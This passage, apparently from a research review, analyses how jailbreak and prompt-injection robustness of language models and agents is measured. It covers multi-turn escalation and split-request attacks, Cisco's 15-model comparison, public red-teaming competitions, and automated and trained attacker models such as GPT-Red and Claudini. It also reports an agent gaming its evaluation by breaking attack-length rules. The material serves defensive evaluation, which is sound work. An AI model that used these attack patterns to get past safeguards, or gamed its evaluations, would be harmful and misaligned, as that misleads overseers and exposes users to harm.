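Part of escalation's advantage in the table could also come from how the judge scores answers. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the same escalating attack, Foot-In-The-Door, on GPT-4o. The attack succeeded 86.8% of the time according to its own judge, but only 17.6% of the time when three judges had to agree. Gradual conversations often end in partial answers, which a lenient judge counts as successes.

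### The same words in one message or several

In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of format by keeping the attacker's words almost identical and changing only how many messages they arrived in. They sent 382 coded requests to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, once as a single prompt and once in pieces that looked harmless separately, then labeled the replies by hand. The single prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time and the divided ones 24.1%, a difference that may be due to chance.

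Although the averages were similar, individual attacks often worked in only one format. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the requests that succeeded in either format worked only when divided, and 8.3% worked only as a single prompt. Testing just one format would have missed many successful attacks. Some models also failed to decode the requests. Among the requests that the models understood, the success rates were 28.7% for single prompts and 36.1% for divided ones.

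Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, started from real conversations instead. They replayed the 537 MHJ conversations on four models, then condensed each conversation into a single prompt in three ways.

| Model | Replayed conversation | Condensed, range of three versions | Condensed, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |
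| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |

Ha and colleagues emphasize that single prompts succeeded up to 17.5 points more often, but that figure gives the single-turn attacker three tries, one with each condensed version, and the conversation only one. When each version is compared with the conversation separately, the condensed prompts succeeded more often on Mistral, less often on Llama, and had mixed results on GPT-4o. On GPT-4o mini, two versions did worse than the conversation and the third matched it. The condensed prompts also got the highest possible harmfulness score less often on that model, 16% to 23% of the time compared with 32% for the conversation.

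The replayed conversations were at a disadvantage because the attackers had written each message in response to a different model and couldn't adapt it to the new model's replies. Even so, most of the attacks worked when condensed into a single turn. Conversation may often matter more for discovering an attack than for delivering it, in which case a program can later run the condensed version.

Some attacks do depend on separate messages. *Jigsaw Puzzles* (2024) splits a harmful question into fragments, and its success rate fell when all the fragments arrived in one prompt, though it stayed fairly high on two of the models. *MultiBreak* (2026) also reports that conversations expose more weaknesses than single prompts, but different programs wrote its conversations and its single prompts, so the two sets may differ in quality.

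An average can also make a narrow effect look general. *APort Vault* (2026) tested attacks that try to make an AI agent authorize payments. In the three middle difficulty levels, 10 of 38,204 single-turn attempts succeeded, compared with 130 of 36,436 multi-turn attempts, a nearly 14-fold increase in the rate. But 112 of the 130 came from one family of attacks that used forged receipts. Without that family, the multi-turn rate was about twice the single-turn rate, and both were below 0.06%.

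These experiments don't isolate the effect of conversation history. A test that did would give single-turn and multi-turn attackers the same number of messages, the same feedback and the same skill, but erase the conversation after every reply to the single-turn attacker. Any remaining difference in their success rates would come from the history.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

The largest comparison of recent models, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026), is less controlled. It covers 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang work at Cisco, which sells AI security products and so benefits when customers worry about the models they buy. The study used 30,090 single-turn prompts, or 2,006 per model, and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in which the attacker could adapt.

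| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | +18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34.1 |
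| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |

Results for eight of the 15 models differed by more than 15 points between the single-turn and multi-turn tests, five upward and three downward. The phrase "collapse under iterative pressure", which the report's subtitle applies to frontier models, describes Gemini 3 Pro well but not Amazon's Nova models. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Nova 2 Lite on the single-turn test but much worse on the multi-turn test.

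An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models found a more uniform pattern, with multi-turn attack success rates two to ten times the single-turn rates, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. The Nova results show that this pattern doesn't hold for every model.

The two tests used different prompts, so the differences in the table don't measure the effect of adding turns. Conley and Chang call their design comparative rather than causal. Profanity and specialized advice were among the types of content that most often got through in single-turn tests, while the multi-turn categories included murder and bomb threats. A model that swears readily but refuses to help with violence would do worse on the single-turn test for reasons unrelated to the number of turns. Cisco's team also chose the prompts partly for their high success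 rates, and the authors did not recheck the existing labels.

The multi-turn percentage is the share of attacks that worked, and each conversation contained about five attacks. The share of conversations in which at least one attack worked could therefore be much higher. Attacks within a conversation are also likely to succeed or fail together, which makes the percentage less certain than if they were independent. For GPT-5.4, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 4 points if every attack was independent, and nearly 9 points if all the attacks in a conversation had the same outcome.

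The two rows for Grok are easier to interpret because they show one model on the same tests with one setting changed. Turning reasoning on reduced the single-turn rate by 10 points and the multi-turn rate by 45. A developer who ran only the single-turn test would have greatly underestimated how much the setting helped.

The study tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product normally adds. Amy Chang, a co-author, told Help Net Security that such safeguards reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Several of the developers have released newer models since the study, so the figures are better evidence of how single-turn and multi-turn tests differ than of which company's models are safest now.

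### Automating the conversation

Cost used to be a good reason to avoid multi-turn tests, because a person had to write each message. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, an attacking language model writes the messages instead, a judge scores the target's replies, and a controller decides whether to continue, retry or start again. The smaller of their two budgets allows 10 exchanges for each of 159 requests, or at most 1,590 calls to the target. At the $0.05 per trial assumed earlier, those calls would cost about $80, plus the cost of the attacker and the judge. Running one $40 human session per request would cost $6,360.

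The same benchmark shows how much multi-turn results depend on choices that testers don't have to make with a fixed list of prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran five attacks with a limit of 50 exchanges and then with a limit of 10. Under the lower limit, one attack's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 64.8% to 30.8%, while another's rose slightly. Across all five attacks, both limits and the different judges, the measured multi-turn attack success rate against GPT-5 ranged from 7.6% to 81.1%.

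The rankings also changed. With the larger budget and the attacks' own judges, the Chain of Attack method beat the Crescendo method on GPT-4o by 92.5% to 74.2%. With the smaller budget and three judges required to agree, Crescendo won by 67.3% to 44.7%. Multi-turn scores are therefore hard to interpret or compare without knowing the budget and judge. A new attack that combined parts of Crescendo and another method did better than both on 19 of 21 models, so the existing attacks had not reached the limit of what automation could find.

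Tests of agents can use a script instead of an attacking model. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) contains 157 sequences of requests from a simulated office worker to an AI agent that can list, read and write files. Most sequences begin with harmless edits and later include a risky request. In one, the worker asks for a summary of a company's rules for releasing software, a routine correction, and advice on meeting a deadline, then asks the agent to remove the requirement for human approval. The test checks the file afterward, so an agent that objects but makes the change still fails.

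Nine models made the unsafe change in 44.4% of cases overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, at 92.9%. In another 20% of cases, the judge couldn't tell whether the file had become unsafe, and the benchmark counted these as safe. If all of these were failures, the overall rate would be 64%.

Checking files makes scoring easier, but somebody still has to decide which changes are unsafe. The approval scenario belongs to a category in which every model failed at least 70% of the time. But some managers are allowed to change an approval rule, and an agent with three file tools may be unable to check who is asking. A high failure rate could mean that agents give up safeguards too easily, or that the scenario gives them too little information.

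Bisconti and colleagues also varied when the risky request arrived. Requests in the first turn succeeded less often than those in turns three to ten, which fits the idea that harmless work makes an agent less likely to refuse a later risky request. But different sequences contained different requests, so the difference may not be due to timing alone. The pattern also varied by model. GPT-5.3 Codex failed 23% of the time overall and 72% on the slowest escalations, while Devstral failed every time on sequences whose risky request came early. Moving the same request to different positions in the same sequence would be a better test of timing.

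The software around the model also affected the results. GPT-5.3 Codex's failure rate fell from 23.1% to 3.8% when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool, but in that setup it also rarely completed the harmless edits. Bisconti and colleagues detected this because they scored ordinary work as well as attacks. Many agent benchmarks would have missed it and shown only a large improvement in safety.

A scripted attacker sends the same next message whether the agent complied, refused or misunderstood, so the test probably understates what a responsive attacker could do. Agents in *Boiling the Frog* also had no browser, email or command line, which rules out many kinds of harm.

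In other attacks, no individual message is harmful. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes the attacks in MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark for agents, this way. A safeguard that examines one message at a time cannot detect such an attack, and neither can a single-turn test that sends the messages separately.

Attackers can also divide a task among several conversations and combine the answers themselves. The *SoK* review covers published attacks of this kind but found no implementation suitable for controlled experiments. A test that follows a single conversation would miss these attacks, however many turns it allowed. To detect them, a developer would have to connect activity across conversations and perhaps across accounts.

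### What a single-turn score predicts

In Cisco's data, a very low single-turn rate was useful to a buyer. Every model below 5% in the single-turn test was below 25% in the multi-turn test, and every model above 25% in the multi-turn test was at 18% or higher in the single-turn test. The single-turn rate was less useful for predicting how much risk remained. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were about half a point apart in the single-turn test but more than 13 points apart in the multi-turn test.

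The 2024 human attacks show a similar pattern. The three open defenses ranked in the same order under automated and human attack, but the gap between RR and LAT grew from 1.7 points to nearly 24. An evaluator could have told from the automated results that DERTA was the weakest, but not that RR was considerably stronger than LAT.

A developer who relies on a single-turn test to claim that a chatbot resists malicious users makes a weak-attack error, because those users can send a second message. If the developer claims only that the chatbot resists isolated messages, a buyer who applies that claim to an ordinary multi-turn chatbot makes a narrow-scope error.

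A multi-turn score can't replace a single-turn score either. In Gibbs and colleagues' experiment on GPT-3.5, every request that worked when divided over several turns also worked as a single prompt. A third of the successful requests worked only as a single prompt, so testing only conversations would have missed them.

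## Human attackers, automated attackers and AI agents that design attacks

In 2024 and 2025, people were usually better attackers than programs. Human testers beat six automated jailbreak methods by wide margins. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues reported, participants succeeded in every scenario that an automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Later evidence mostly suggests that the programs researchers had tried were poor, rather than that automation is a poor way to find attacks, at least when a program can check whether an attack has achieved its goal.

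### Manual and automated attempts on Crucible

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analyzed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. The challenges ran on Crucible, a free website from Dreadnode, the researchers' employer. In many of them, the user has to get a language model to reveal a secret string, and the site checks the answer automatically. Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded.

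The researchers had to infer which users had automated their attempts, because nobody had asked them. They split each user's attempts on a challenge into sessions at gaps of more than five minutes. They counted sessions with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in a minute, as automated, and sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual. For less obvious cases, they trained a classifier on features such as the regularity of the timing, and had two language models read the sessions it flagged. If a user had even one automated session on a challenge, the researchers put all of that user's attempts on it in the automated group.

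This method puts many of the most persistent users in the automated group almost by definition. Manual sessions averaged eight attempts. If every attempt had an independent 1.97% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed 15% of the time, and at least one of 100 would succeed 86% of the time, whether a person or a program wrote them. Automation does help by allowing more attempts, but the comparison doesn't show that a program's attempts are better than a person's. Users who can write a script may also be more skilled, and the manual group probably includes many beginners, since 41% of all users never solved a challenge.

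Successful manual work was faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated work. Mulla and colleagues note that people rarely write a script for a challenge they can solve in a few minutes, so easy challenges lower the median for manual work. They recommend that people invent attacks and programs try variations. Their data don't clearly support this combination, because users who combined manual and automated work solved 63.1% of their challenges, while users who only automated solved 76.9%. Some of the first group may have turned to automation after failing by hand, which would make their challenges harder on average.

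Dreadnode develops environments for AI red teaming and benefits if readers conclude that automated testing works. Some of the paper's counts are also inconsistent. One of the language models flagged 881 sessions as automated, but the paper gives the total flagged by either model as 868. Many challenges used older models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Secret strings also suit automation for the same reason passwords do.

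### Public competitions

Competitions attract many more human attackers than a developer could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which people competed for money on Gray Swan Arena, a red-teaming website. The organizers continuously added the participants' attacks to open benchmarks and live leaderboards.

A later competition on the same site offered $40,000 in prizes for prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The models acted as agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final reply. A program usually checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.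 The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored the competition, and the targets included some of those developers' models.

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Both models look much less robust when the results are counted by scenario, because at least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

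The prize money came to about 15 cents per attempt, or $4.63 per successful attempt. Human attacks can therefore be cheap for an organizer, although these figures exclude the cost of running the competition and the participants' unpaid time. But an organizer can't hold a three-week competition every time a developer changes a model.

A few inventive people can also matter more than a large number of average ones. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of near-identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. Each of the four groups with the widest reach came from a single participant, and one participant's attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A developer who hires ten testers may easily miss the person who would have found such an attack.

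Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, because the attackers saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers would usually know less. But more skilled attackers with the same information could exceed these rates.

### How competition attacks age

Dziemian and colleagues turned 2,679 of the successful attacks into a fixed benchmark and replayed them on 15 models. The success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

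Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks came from successes against Claude Opus 4.5. If 60% of those 44 worked against a new model and all the others failed, its measured attack success rate would be about 1%, even though most of the strongest attacks in the set had succeeded.

Kurakin and colleagues report that by fall 2026, attacks from the arena succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The decline may partly reflect better general resistance, but the organizers had also given developers the attacks that beat their models, so developers could have trained on them. Dziemian and colleagues expected the benchmark to become outdated and planned to hold new competitions every quarter. They also kept most of the attack texts private.

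### More capable attackers

An automated attacker can improve when the model behind it does. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured this with more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that these models would carry out attacks. Each attacker then used four jailbreak methods, modeled on human ones, on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 tries per request.

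The researchers measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. For each target, they fitted the curve

logit(ASR) ≈ *a* + *b*δ

where logit(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and δ is the attacker's exam score minus the target's, after the same transformation. Suppose *a* = 0 and *b* = 2. An attacker that matches its target then succeeds 50% of the time, while an attacker that scores 50% on the exam succeeds only 12% of the time against a target that scores 73%.

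Panfilov and colleagues use the curve to predict that human testers will become less effective as models improve, but no people took part in the study. The forecast treats a human attacker as a model with an exam score of 89.8%, although exam knowledge is a doubtful measure of someone's skill at persuasion. The study found that attack success was more closely related to scores in social science than in science and engineering. People can also learn new methods and use AI tools.

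Capability doesn't fully determine a target's resistance either. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted, which the researchers attribute to heavy safety training. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the correlation between a model's score on a science exam and its attack success rate was only −0.31, which could easily be due to chance. Panfilov and colleagues' success rates may be somewhat too high, because each request got up to 25 tries and one false alarm from the judge was enough to count it as broken.

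Kurakin and colleagues found a similar pattern in prompt injection, using newer models and the swarm of cooperating agents described earlier. The table shows how often the swarm succeeded within 150 tries for each model that ran it.

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
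| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |

None of the three weaker attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself with a limit of 320 tries, it succeeded in 34% of scenarios. A robustness claim can therefore become outdated when better attackers appear, even if the model hasn't changed.

Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 65% of its attacks on Gemini 3.8 Flash when it had no prepared strategies. Letting it save each strategy that worked and reuse it in later scenarios also helped, raising its success rate to 95%.

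Kurakin and colleagues turned off the separate filters that normally protect Gemini, so these rates don't apply to finished products. The attacker's goals were also harmless actions chosen at random, and a model might be better at resisting an obviously malicious one. Even so, the gap between the arena's attacks and the swarm's suggests that reading the arena result as general resistance to prompt injection would be a large weak-attack error.

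In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI trained a model specifically to attack by having it and several defending models practice against each other. The attacker earned a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing the user's task. In scenarios from the $40,000 competition, an ordinary GPT-5.5 model limited to one attack roughly matched the human participants. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios, so the participants had left many attacks undiscovered.

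Nasr and colleagues' study ranked people and programs in the opposite order, though the two comparisons used different targets and methods. OpenAI also ran the test and built the attacker. During training, GPT-Red often had access to the probabilities that the target assigned to its words, which outsiders usually can't see.

OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train GPT-5.6 and to evaluate it. If a model has been trained against one attacker, that attacker's failure is weak evidence that others would fail too. Wallace and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by encouraging varied attacks and including tests unlike the training scenarios.

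### Agents that break published defenses

A more ambitious approach is to have an agent read a defense's code and write a program to break it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 75 defenses for image classifiers, of which 24 were simplified versions from a self-study course and 51 were real research code. An attack succeeded if it reduced a defense's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

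The agent that did best on the exercises, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 of 24. The preprint gives the agent's score on research code as nine of 51 in one place and six of 51 in others. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) used the lower figure in the final version, published in July 2025, and added newer results.

| Agent | Exercises broken | Research defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
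| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 were almost equal on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research defenses. Someone who tested only on the exercises, which are easier to run, would have missed most of the improvement.

Many attempts failed before the models could try an attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 research defenses running in a usable form. It obtained usable gradients for 22, made a simple attack work on 13 and completed a full attack on 11. None of the models in the preprint broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of one software library. People have the same trouble with old research code. The researchers could reproduce the defenses from only 46 of the 211 suitable papers they started with.

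These scores are from 2025. AI agents have since become much better at software work, so current agents would probably break more defenses. Even in 2025, an attempt cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense.

### Agents that invent attack methods

*Claudini*, which first appeared in March 2026, gave AI agents 33 published attack algorithms and asked them to write better ones. An agent proposed a change, ran it, looked at the score and tried again. The agents' best algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 held-out requests against a safety filter from OpenAI, compared with 47.5% for the best existing algorithm. The agents' algorithms also outperformed existing ones against Meta-SecAlign, where the best reached the 100% reported earlier.

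The agents mostly combined parts of older algorithms and adjusted their settings. They rarely produced new ideas, and an agent that started with only one older algorithm did much worse. The task also suits automation particularly well because older methods provide a strong starting point and the score gives the agent detailed numerical feedback, according to an abstract listed by MATS, a research program.

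Part of the agents' lead came from comparing them with badly tuned older methods. That abstract, from an earlier version of the study, reports a 56% success rate against Meta-SecAlign for the best older method. The current version reports 82%, after an ordinary optimization program had tuned the older methods. Password researchers had made a similar mistake when they ran Hashcat with its default rules.

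*Claudini* proposes attacks by such agents as a minimum bar for any new defense. It argues that adaptive testing no longer requires a skilled person with time to spare, so developers have little excuse for leaving it out. An agent can also repeat the same search on several defenses. Ma and colleagues complain that the attacks in Nasr and colleagues' study are hard to reproduce because they often involved a person.

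However, the algorithms in *Claudini* need access to the target's internal gradients, so outsiders can't run them directly on proprietary models. They also search for text that forces a particular output, so they test only part of a defense that uses outside rules to limit an agent's actions. Ma and colleagues' AutoDojo avoids the first problem because the only feedback it needs is whether each attack worked.

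Using a ready-made attacker doesn't guarantee a strong test. *APEX* (2026), a paper on a defense for AI agents, tried AutoDojo with one model and found that it did little better than the original attacks. The researchers left it out of their main adaptive tests because it put too little pressure on the defense, and said that a broader evaluation would need other attacks. That was reasonable, but passing the available automated test showed little about how the defense would perform against a stronger one. If most developers adopted the same attacker as a minimum bar, they might also tune their defenses to it, as they can with a fixed benchmark.

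Handwritten adaptive attacks can be weak too. In *AgentDyn* (2026), they succeeded 2.1% of the time on GPT-5 Mini, 5.6% on GPT-5.1 and 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper concludes that attacks are developing more slowly than defenses. But Nasr and colleagues' automated search had succeeded 75% of the time on an undefended GPT-5 Mini on different tasks. The difference in tasks may explain some of that gap, but the gap is too large to treat the 2.1% as evidence that GPT-5 Mini resists adaptive attackers in general.

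### What becomes cheap and what stays expensive

Suppose a developer wants to know whether planted text can make its email assistant forward a confidential file. A program can check whether the assistant sent it. At the $0.05 per trial assumed earlier, 320 tries cost $16, plus the cost of running the attacker. That is less than the assumed $40 for one human session. For a goal like this, cost is no longer a good reason to use only stored prompts, and better automated attacks should reduce weak-attack error.

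Training a specialized attacker is much more expensive. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of that type. A large developer can spread that cost over many tests, but an academic group can't. Unless developers share such attackers, outsiders may have to use weaker ones to test new models.

An attacker might instead want the assistant to write a slightly misleading summary before a board meeting. No particular action by the assistant would show that the attack had succeeded, and people may disagree about whether a summary is misleading. The developer would need a clear standard and probably human judges. A better search for attacks doesn't remove that work, and may add to it by producing more replies to check.

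A bad scoring rule also does more harm when the search is powerful. Late in one *Claudini* run, an agent began to exploit the evaluation, for example by making its attack text longer than the rules allowed. The reported score improved greatly, but performance on separate test cases did not. Wallace and colleagues had to reject attacks that changed parts of the system a real attacker couldn't reach. In both studies, the researchers could write down what counted as cheating. With a vague harm such as a misleading summary, an attacker might instead learn to elicit outputs that the judge wrongly flags as harmful, and the test would overstate the danger.

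Programs can already produce many goals. Kurakin and colleagues built their random goals from 249 imitation tools in 53 subject areas, all created with Gemini. This makes a test broad with little effort, but a developer can't learn from it which goals real attackers have or how much damage they could do. Dziemian and colleagues wrote their scenarios with AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. The harms in these scenarios are more recognizable, but there are only 41 scenarios.

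Cheaper attacks could therefore leave narrow-scope error in place or make it worse. If testing for file theft becomes cheaper but testing for misleading summaries doesn't, a developer with a fixed budget has more reason to test for file theft, and buyers may still assume the result covers both.

Some robustness claims would be easier to interpret if they included the cost of an attack. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 that worked across many requests. A buyer can compare these estimates with a plausible attacker's budget, which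 is difficult with only a success rate. But the estimates apply to the attacks available in July 2026, and would fall if an AI agent found a cheaper method.

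## What attackers do in practice and what developers report at release

To compare an attack's cost with an attacker's budget, a buyer needs to know who attacks AI systems and what they try. There is less evidence about this than about benchmarks, and most of it comes from the companies that run the systems under attack.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

At a research seminar on machine learning security in July 2022, attendees from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". Researchers had published many attacks that use a model's gradients, but practitioners seemed not to worry about them. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

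They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example, an input altered to make a model err. They then examined data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing pages, websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts then had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recounts that attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching logos in 100 pages that looked like deliberate attempts at evasion.

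This sample of pages shows that simple tricks can cause problems for a modern detector, but it doesn't rule out that someone used a sophisticated one. If an attacker had altered a page so well that the detector confidently called it harmless, which is the goal of a gradient attack, the company's collection process would never have sent that page to the experts. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in 2023, they answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

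*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reach similar conclusions about intrusion detection. Both cite work led by Apruzzese, so they add little independent evidence about attackers. But the second paper explains that gradient attacks would be hard in this field because outsiders can't see the detectors' gradients and the detectors aren't designed to answer outsiders' queries.

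Real systems can also limit the feedback attackers get. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries, and few events reach the deep learning model at the bottom. Attackers also see the result only after a delay. An evaluator who tests only the deep learning model, with instant answers and unlimited queries, gives the attacker advantages that a real spammer doesn't have.

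Researchers rarely measure the human effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among 1,549 accepted at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort. Most attack papers use the number of queries to measure the resources an attack needs. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. The winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first, which suggests that using fewer queries took more work, though the teams may have started at different times. At the $0.05 per trial assumed earlier, the 288 extra queries would cost about $14, less than most experts charge for an hour.

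An attack that is easy for an evaluator may be hard for an attacker, and vice versa. An evaluator with a copy of the model can run a gradient attack on thousands of inputs overnight, while a scammer without a copy can't run it directly. The scammer can stretch a logo in a minute, but the evaluator can't test that trick properly without knowing which changes a victim would overlook. Someone who knocks over a stop sign instead of subtly altering it is likewise choosing the easier attack.

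### What outsiders can reach

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who build AI systems what an outsider could do to those systems. A standard gradient attack requires the attacker to submit inputs and get the model itself, and only 4.1% reported that outsiders could do both. 34.6% reported that outsiders could at least submit inputs.

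They also compared the number of queries that outsiders can send with the number that published attacks need when the attacker can't see inside the model.

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.6% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
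| Unlimited | 15.5% | – |

The other 19.1% didn't answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker, because few systems set their limit at the number of queries that most of the attacks need. But the mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more, which make up 24% of the sample.

The survey measures exposure, so it doesn't show how many of these systems have been attacked. Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Their figures therefore apply better to a company's internal classifier than to a public chatbot, which anyone can query, or an open-weight model, whose gradients anyone can compute.

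### Testing finished products

Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work there, report that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. One model that takes both images and text usually refused to help with illegal activities when asked in a text prompt, but often complied when the same instructions appeared inside an image. They also observe, without giving counts, that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than the strings that GCG produces.

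Simple techniques can be hard to put into a fixed test. In one operation, the team used handwritten prompt injections to identify a product's internal functions. A second injection made the product write a program that called those functions, and running the program leaked private user data. The attack used no gradients, but it couldn't have been reproduced with a fixed list of prompts because the second step depended on what the first had revealed.

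This weakens an argument that defenders of easily automated tests might draw from Apruzzese and colleagues' work. If real attackers avoid sophisticated mathematics, evaluators have less reason to run gradient attacks, but it doesn't follow that a single stored prompt is a good model of what attackers do. The phishing contestants and Microsoft's testers both relied on knowing the system and its users. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also points out that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

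Bullwinkel and colleagues start from the harm a product could cause and work backward to the ways someone might cause it. A model that summarizes patient records needs different tests from the same model used for creative writing. They also run tests for which no benchmark exists. In one case, they jailbroke a model and connected it to speech software to explore whether it could run a voice scam from beginning to end. This demonstration had no success rate that could be reported on a leaderboard.

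The team automates some of its testing. It built PyRIT, an open-source tool that its testers use heavily, because the number of products had made fully manual testing impractical. But a red team's successes show which attacks would work, and criminals may be using different ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise prioritizing simple attacks because real adversaries are more likely to try them, and they base this advice partly on Apruzzese and colleagues' study.

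### Abuse that developers detect

Developers' reports on banned accounts are more direct evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI described Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that had used ChatGPT, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators set up a fake research center in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge documents that they passed off as leaks. Some of their claims spread so widely that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets.

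Much of this work consists of requests that would be harmless from someone else. When a model drafts an opinion article, it is hard for the model to detect that the journalist is invented, so the user may not need a jailbreak. A very low attack success rate on a jailbreak benchmark would therefore be little evidence that a product resists such campaigns. An investigation of their accounts stopped these operators.

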